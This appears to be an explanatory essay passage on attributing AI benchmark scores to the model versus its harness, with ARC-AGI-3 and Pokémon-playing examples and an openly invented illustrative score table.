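Even with every cell filled in, the question of how much of a score belongs to the model may have no single answer. Suppose two models try the same tasks with and without a harness:

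| Invented scores | Bare | With harness | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong model | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Gain from stronger model | 35 | 80 | |

The harness is worth 5 points or 50, depending on the model. Going from the weak bare model to the strong one with a harness adds 85 points. If the model changes first, it receives credit for 35 points and the harness for 50. If the harness comes first, it receives credit for 5 points and the model for 80. The remainder that belongs to neither alone is

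90 − 40 − 10 + 5 = 45

Statisticians call this an interaction. It arises here because the harness helps only a model that can use it. An evaluator could average over the two orders, which credits the model with 57.5 points and the harness with 27.5. This splits the 45 points evenly, but the even split is a convention that nothing in the data supports over any other.

The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. The harness multiplies the weak model's score by 2 and the strong model's by 2.25, so as a ratio its effect is almost the same for both. The claim that a harness "helps strong models more" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

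Real results show a similar pattern. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which an agent keeps a memory and writes a program to simulate the game's rules as it discovers them. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2 per cent with this harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 on the same games, and GPT-5.5's official score was 0.4. The harness raised the stronger model's score by about 72 points and the weaker model's by roughly 50, although the weaker model's score grew by a much larger factor. These figures are rough, because the official 0.4 does not come from the same run of public games and the budgets differed.

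GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect within one model. In the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points. In the Provider Adapter, it added less than one point, because the score at low effort was already near the maximum. An evaluator who tested only in the Provider Adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters.

### Harnesses that do more

Other harnesses let a model write and run code, which again raises the question of what does the planning. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 solved every level with basic tools for searching files and running scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. The company compares its 99.95 per cent with the official score of 30.16 per cent, but the 25 games are apparently the public ones, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The company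 also has an interest in promoting its own software, and ARC Prize does not verify such claims by default.

Astra behaved similarly when ARC Prize let it run code in a research harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is an accurate description of the score. But Astra wrote the solver itself, from rules it had worked out, whereas in other setups people give the model a finished solver such as Fast Downward. Astra therefore deserves credit for making the search possible, even though the computer carried it out.

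A harness can also contain knowledge that its builders gained from the games. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a harness from Duke University that lets a model use Python code to look up and process its past actions. It solved all three games that were public at the time, in about as many actions as people need. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with and without it. A large gain on familiar games is therefore weak evidence that a harness will help on a new one, so the evaluator should choose the harness before seeing the test tasks.

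The software company Agno offers an example of the fourth test. According to Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 after it received notes that a stronger model had written, and it then needed fewer tokens per game than the stronger model. If the figures hold up, the small model's weights were good enough to play well once the stronger model had explored the games, but the figures do not show that the small model could have explored them itself. The games follow fixed rules, so notes from an earlier run may amount to a guide to the same game. Testing the small model with notes from a different set of games would show whether the notes contained general lessons.

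Astra's notes, written in a shorthand it invented, would be an interesting test case for such a transfer. For instance, "14+=(59,11)" records where to click to lengthen a part of the puzzle. ARC Prize did not report whether another model could play from these notes.

### Pokémon

The dispute about harnesses reached a wide audience a year before ARC-AGI-3. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red*, and Claude spent days lost in caves and towns. In May, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game, on a stream run by Joel Zhang, an engineer who did not work for Google. Google's chief executive celebrated the result, and many viewers concluded that Gemini was the better player.

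Zhang himself warned against the comparison, because the two models had different tools and received different information. His harness read the game's memory to show Gemini which squares it could walk on, and kept a map of the areas Gemini had explored. For long routes and boulder puzzles, Gemini could call further copies of itself with specialised instructions. Claude's harness had some navigation help and a place for notes, but no comparable map. Zhang also kept improving his harness while Gemini was playing.

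The additional copies were also Gemini, so the route-finding counts as the model's capability. The map was part of the deployment, and it stored what Gemini had seen and kept it in view. Claude lacked that kind of memory when it walked back into the same dead end. Finding out which model played better would have required running Claude in Zhang's harness and Gemini in Anthropic's. Nobody did this on either stream, so the result showed only that one system had finished the game.

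Developers have since moved to sparser harnesses. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, with a "minimal, vision-only harness", and OpenAI reports the same of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that receives only screenshots has to navigate on its own, which removes the main objection to the 2025 comparison. Strands Agents still wondered how much Anthropic's minimal harness had contributed. The question is fair because any program that runs a game this long determines what the model still sees of its earlier play.

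OpenAI cites the *FireRed* result as a reason to suspect that the harness was responsible for the same model's very poor performance on ARC-AGI-3. Its later experiment supports this suspicion, but the two tests also differ in how much a model could know beforehand. *FireRed* came out in 2004, and the web is full of guides to it, so a model may already know where to go next. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, it first has to find out what the buttons do.
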